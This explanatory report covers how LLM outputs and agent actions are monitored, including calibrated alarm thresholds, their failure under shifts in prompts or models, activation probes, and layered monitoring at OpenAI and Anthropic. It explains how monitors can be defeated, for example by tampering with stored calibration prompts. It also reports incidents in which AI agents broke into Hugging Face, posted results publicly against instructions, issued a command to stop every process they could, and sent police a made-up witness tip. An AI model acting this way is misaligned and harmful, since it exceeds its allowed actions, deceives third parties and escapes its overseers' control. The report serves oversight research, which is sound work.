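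Frequent false alarms probably also lowered the share of onsets caught, because Itkin counted an alarm before the onset as a miss. A monitor that could foresee false statements would therefore score badly in Itkin's test. PREWARN counts the same early alarm as a success. Each rule suits the question being tested. The change-point model behind Itkin's test assumes that the text before an error gives no hint of it, so any earlier alarm must be a coincidence. PREWARN leaves open whether such hints exist and compares early alarms with random ones.

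Most of the gap between the real detectors and the limit is due to the quality of the score. The recurrent network's score provided 0.78 units of evidence per token instead of 3.5, which alone would raise the expected delay to ln(100)/0.78, or 5.9 tokens. Multiplying the score by a constant can't shorten the delay, because the threshold has to rise by the same factor. Adding a consistency check with five new responses didn't help either. About two thirds of the improvement over the linear classifier came from judging each token better, and much of the rest from adding up evidence over time.

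### Thresholds with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

A threshold that flags 5% of sound responses in one sample may flag 7% in the next by chance, particularly if the sample is small. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that accounts for this variation. The paper's monitor receives a safety score at each step of a response and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. Low scores indicate danger, so a higher λ causes more alarms.

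To set the threshold, the operator collects n sound responses and calculates F(λ), the share of them in which a threshold of λ would raise an alarm at any step. The method then chooses the largest λ that satisfies:

(n/(n + 1)) × F(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The highest acceptable false-alarm rate is ε. If λ flags k of the n responses, the left side equals (k + 1)/(n + 1), as if there were one more response that is always a false alarm.

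Suppose an operator has 99 sound responses and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The number of false alarms, k, must satisfy (k + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05, so at most four are allowed. The operator records the lowest score each response reached. If the five smallest of these scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22, which flags the four responses that fell below it. Any higher threshold would flag a fifth.

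The guarantee follows from ranking. If the next sound response comes from the same source as the other 99, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The response causes a false alarm only if that score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5%. The guarantee holds regardless of how good the scores are or what distribution they follow.

With fewer than 19 sound responses, no threshold can meet a 5% limit on false alarms, because 1/(n + 1) is above 0.05. The guarantee also holds only on average over the samples the operator might have collected, so an unlucky sample could produce a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 8%.

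Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter version, which needs more data but keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for all but a small chosen share of possible samples. For a closely related method, Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator needs at least 59 independent sound cases to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. With only 59, the threshold must flag none of them, because a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has less than a 5% chance of raising no alarm in 59 sound cases (0.95^59 = 4.8%).

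Because F(λ) counts an alarm at any step, the guarantee covers repeated checks within a response, but not across a whole conversation. If each of ten sound responses has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

### How early the calibrated alarms came

Schirmer and colleagues tested their monitors on Claude Haiku 4.5's and Mistral-7B's solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A process reward model with 7 billion parameters scored each step for safety. False alarms stayed within the limit. When the monitors flagged a wrong solution, they did so about halfway through on average.

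That is early enough to save computation and stop a wrong final answer, but probably too late to warn of the first error. The study labelled only final answers, so it can't show where the reasoning went wrong. But if first errors came as early here as in the traces Zhu and colleagues examined, most alarms came after the first error.

The study also compared its single threshold with e-valuators, more complex monitors that train a separate estimator for each step. The e-valuators tended to catch more wrong solutions, but later. Schirmer and colleagues see the threshold's earlier alarms as an advantage. Part of the difference in timing may arise because each monitor's average delay covers only the solutions it caught. If the e-valuators also caught errors that became apparent only near the end, those would raise their average.

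The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, scoring each step by the probability of its least likely token. They had found this score at least as informative as the other probability-based scores they tried. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, the verifier caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, and the token probabilities caught about half. A score with no information would catch about 30%, so the token probabilities were of some use, but far less than the trained verifier.

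A 30% false-alarm rate would be too high for most products. Haiku solved 90% of the problems, so at that rate a monitor would raise 27 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones for every 100 solutions.

The monitor's performance in tests on harmful content also depended on the score it used. It caught nearly all the harmful responses in Li and colleagues' FineHarm dataset when it used a classifier they had trained to judge unfinished text. It never caught as many as 80% of the harmful responses when it used Llama Guard on conversations in which people had tried to provoke an older model. False alarms stayed within the limit in both tests.

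This can happen because the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that assigned random scores would also satisfy it, while catching about 5% of failures at a 5% limit. An operator who cares more about misses can instead collect failed responses and choose the smallest threshold that misses no more than a set share of them. This leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled, and in the mathematics tests it was high when the researchers allowed few misses. Lowering both error rates requires scores that better distinguish failed responses from successful ones.

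### What the guarantee assumes about the future

The ranking argument works only if future sound responses are exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold, meaning that every ordering of the old and new responses is equally likely. If users start to ask different questions, or the company changes the model, the lowest scores may shift and the 5% rate may no longer hold. The labels must also be correct. Like calibration, the rate is an average, so it can be much higher for some kinds of question than for others.

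A threshold can produce many more false alarms than intended when the prompts change. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of the prompts in a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. The activation-based detector described above flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the model. A monitor that used the perplexity of short windows of text flagged 12.2% to 17.4%. They used only 200 prompts to set each threshold, but calculated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9%.

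Even small changes in the inputs can raise a monitor's false alarm rate. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold on text similarity flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies used to set it. When the request templates and source formats changed, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of another's. In Gao's test on agent runs, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

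Updating the model can have the same effect even if the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying model. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In every test where the rate at least doubled or halved, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have missed the change. An update can also change token probabilities, so a threshold on them would probably need the same caution.

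An operator can watch for such changes by comparing recent scores with older ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this with a sliding window and detected 86.8% of the shifts tested. With a window of 100, detection took about 40 steps on average. But this second monitor needs its own threshold, and on mixed production traffic it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

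The usual fix is to reset the threshold using recent data. After a model update, Shire and Kim did this by running stored harmless prompts through the new model. This required no new labels and brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine cases in their first set of tests. But someone who can tamper with the stored prompts can defeat the fix. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the stored set, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

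Restoring the false-alarm rate can also show that a monitor was weaker than it looked. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the activation-based detector's threshold using real users' prompts, its false-alarm rate on Llama-2 returned to about 5%, but its average detection rate across twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of its earlier success had depended on a threshold that also flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts.

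## Monitoring agents before they act

An agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It writes a request, known as a tool call, to search the web, change a file or submit a form. A program carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next action.

A tool call is output, but it has no effect until the program executes it. Suppose the model in the loan example can also apply for the loan, and at token 400 it writes a tool call to apply for one that the user can't afford. An alarm at that point comes after both commitment and onset, but it can still stop the application. The monitor can prevent the bad action without predicting it, as long as it recognises the request before the program executes it.

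### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, used in the company's own tests, that checks in real time whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other automated monitors review the transcripts of recent evaluations afterwards. In tests run inside Anthropic's sandbox tools, which isolate a model from outside systems, these monitors found no model that had broken out, but they did find configuration mistakes that models had used.

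| When the monitor checks | Delay | Harm possible before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | A wait at every checked action | Harm from actions that the check wrongly cleared |
| While the agent keeps working | None, unless the monitor pauses the agent | Harm from the actions taken before the pause |
| After the session | None | Harm from the whole session |

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and each check takes two seconds. Checking every action adds almost seven minutes. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of sound actions, independently of one another, it will interrupt 87% of sound runs at least once. But perhaps only five of the 200 actions change anything outside the agent's workspace, for example by sending a message or making a payment. Checking only those five adds ten seconds and interrupts about 5% of sound runs. Checking selectively requires the operator to know in advance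 which kinds of action can do damage.

A false alarm in a later review takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the work. The review can also use a slower and more capable model. In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the tool use and reasoning of its internal coding agents after each session, and sent suspicious cases to people.

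Reading long records can be expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files from a message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators relied on AI to read this material, at a cost of roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. A routine review would need far less detail.

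Some actions are also impossible to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it also submitted them to the contest's public page on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records used it.

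### When each action looks acceptable

A check on single actions can miss harm that builds up over a sequence. In an example from *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a customer of a simulated shop wanted to exchange a pair of boots and return another item, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. The agent processed the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. A rule that checks the order's status before each action would have allowed the return and rejected only the exchange, after the agent had already made the mistake.

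OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. It paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. That rating may be too lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates, but says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it is still working to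 reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Predicting failure from the steps so far

PrefixGuard is a method for predicting, while an agent is still working, whether its run will fail. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. It raises an alarm the first time this estimate reaches a threshold. The method dates from May 2026, and the figures here come from a September revision.

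The monitor reads only what an observer of the agent could see. A fixed program turns each step into a record with seven fields: background data, what the agent observed, its action, the tool, the tool's inputs, the result and the status. The software converts the words in the record into weighted counts and sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 kinds of event. A small recurrent network then keeps a running summary of the events and updates the estimate. This takes little computation because no language model has to read the record. Training requires only finished runs marked as successes or failures, not labels for each step.

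In one example, an agent had to get picture messages working on a customer's phone. It kept repeating repairs but left the phone on an old 2G network, and gave up at step 20. PrefixGuard raised its first alarm at step 13. In another run of the same task, which started the same way, the estimated risk stayed low as the agent switched the phone to 4G/5G and solved the problem.

Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on four benchmarks: WebArena (tasks in a web browser), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (a wide range of tasks) and TerminalBench (command-line work). The runs came from 17 agent programs and 39 language models. PrefixGuard had a higher PR-AUC at every horizon on every benchmark than four older methods for monitoring business processes and computer logs. Its average lead over the best of them ranged from 12.0 percentage points on TerminalBench to 21.9 on WebArena.

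DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model, did far worse than PrefixGuard at the same task. With a horizon of three steps and no training examples, its PR-AUC was 0.450, 0.396, 0.080 and 0.107 on the four benchmarks. Using it also required a model call at every step.

Most of PrefixGuard's advantage came from using the full record of each step. The best older method used only the agent's choice of tool and whether the call succeeded. Tracking the order of events made little difference by comparison. It raised PR-AUC by 2.4 points on WebArena and 0.5 on SkillsBench, but lowered it by about 2 points on the other two benchmarks.

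For the alarms, the researchers set each threshold to allow false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Averaged over the horizons, the share of failed runs that PrefixGuard caught ranged from 56.1% on one benchmark to 93.0% on another. Two of the older methods did at least as well on some benchmarks, catching 81% to 100% of failures on three of them. But their alarms came just before the end:

| Method | Average lead before the end of the run |
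|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | 0.15 to 0.39 |
| Older methods | 0.03 to 0.12 |

If these figures are shares of the run's length, as their scale suggests, PrefixGuard would give three to eight steps of warning in a 20-step run, and the older methods would give one or two.

That lead time is measured to the end of the run, not to the start of the failure. In the boots example, the harm happened when the agent processed the return. An alarm after that point would still count as early, even though the exchange was already impossible. PrefixGuard's alarms may therefore save computation or bring in a person sooner without preventing the decisive mistake.

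Marking runs only as successes or failures also hides harmful actions in runs that succeed. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for the simulated shop, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. Of 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule. A monitor trained on outcomes learns to treat such runs as acceptable, so an operator who wants the rules followed has to check for violations separately. A rule can also improve forecasts of failure. An agent that had made two changes without looking anything up in between had an estimated 31% risk of failing within three steps, compared with 10% for agents in a similar situation that had looked something up after their last change.

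The tests didn't measure performance on new tasks or new agents. Some of PrefixGuard's success may come from recognising tasks that agents often fail.

### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A monitor can rank risky steps well and still give poor alarms, because PR-AUC compares individual steps while a false alarm affects a whole run. Suppose a tool fails halfway through a 20-step run, the risk score jumps to 0.9, and the agent then recovers and succeeds. Only one of the 20 steps has a misleading score, which hardly changes the ranking, but any threshold up to 0.9 makes the whole run a false alarm. If one in five successful runs contains a jump like this, limiting false alarms to 10% of successful runs requires a threshold above 0.9, and the monitor then misses every failed run whose score stays below that threshold.

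Looking further ahead consistently gave PrefixGuard more lead time, but made it catch fewer failures on SkillsBench and, at the longest horizons, on τ²-Bench. A long horizon labels more early steps as risky, including many that resemble the early steps of successful runs. The researchers therefore treat the horizon as a choice between warning earlier and catching more failures.

Gao found a larger gap in October with monitors that read an agent's activations. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's results contain a planted instruction to do something the user didn't ask for. The monitor read the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model just after the model received the planted instruction, and predicted whether the agent would follow it. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which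 the agent followed the instruction.

The test was difficult partly because each case consisted of ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the limit. If the attempts were independent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of them to stay within the limit. That may be too strict for an agent that tries each task once. The test also had only 38 harmful cases, and Gao had required 40 in advance, so he treats the result as insufficiently supported.

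A second agent benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, gave an AUROC of 0.874 but had too few sound cases for the calibrated policy to set a threshold. Gao wanted to be 95% sure of keeping false alarms within 10%, which takes at least 29 independent sound cases, and the benchmark had only 23.

Gao also compared activations with what an observer could see at the same moment. The activations were useful in two tests that did not involve agents' actions, one on recognising high-stakes requests and one on predicting refusals. Monitors that combined activations with visible information caught 64% and 72% of the cases at the 5% setting. In the two agent tests, the activations contained information about what the agent would do, but Gao did not establish that they added anything to the visible information.

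In theory, any advantage of activation probes over text monitors should be practical. A model computes its activations from the text it has read and written, so a monitor with the same text and unlimited computing power could in principle work out everything the activations reveal. Real monitors have limited computing power, and a probe can get the same information with less computation. The argument fails for an observer who sees only part of the text, such as a customer who receives a summary of the reasoning.

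### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI combines both kinds of monitor for agents inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists four automated layers followed by a human response:

| Layer | What it is |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model-based reviewer |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | Automated investigation |

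The probes are the only layer that clearly doesn't rely on output. They check the model's internal activity at every token and pass concerning signals on for closer examination, so they can react before the model has finished writing a tool call. The later layers presumably read what the agent wrote and did, as OpenAI's monitor did in March. They take longer, so unless the software holds the tool call, the agent may have acted by the time they finish. OpenAI says it aims to let people intervene before an incident escalates, which allows for some unwanted actions before the alarm.

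Starting with the check that uses the least computation reduces the total, as it did when Anthropic combined a probe with a classifier. But if the reviewer receives only what the probes pass on, it can't catch a problem the probes miss, even one that is obvious in the text.

The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence that monitoring an agent's output can give early warning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, which concludes that its current monitor of written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor gave no warning because it was not running during the test. OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what had happened, so the estimate may be optimistic, but a day is ample time to stop an agent.

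### A false tip that went unnoticed for ten weeks

An incident at Anthropic shows how long a harmful action can stay unnoticed in a company's own records. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

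Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept it from reaching any investigator, which limited the harm before any monitor at Anthropic did.

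It isn't clear which monitors were running during the test or why the tip took so long to find. The logs contained the evidence from the first night, so the delay was in reading them or recognising what they showed. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

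A check before execution might also have missed the tip if it had only enforced the test's instructions. These barred Claude from buying anything, opening or using accounts, giving personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not bar it from filling in and sending ordinary forms. A classifier that looks for escapes and unexpected internet access probably would not have flagged the tip either, because the test itself had sent Claude to the page.

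A broader rule could have stopped the submission by holding every form addressed to an outside organisation until a person or a second model had read it. The delay would be a nuisance for a customer whose agent books flights all day, but this was an automated test late at night, and nobody was waiting for the form to go through.
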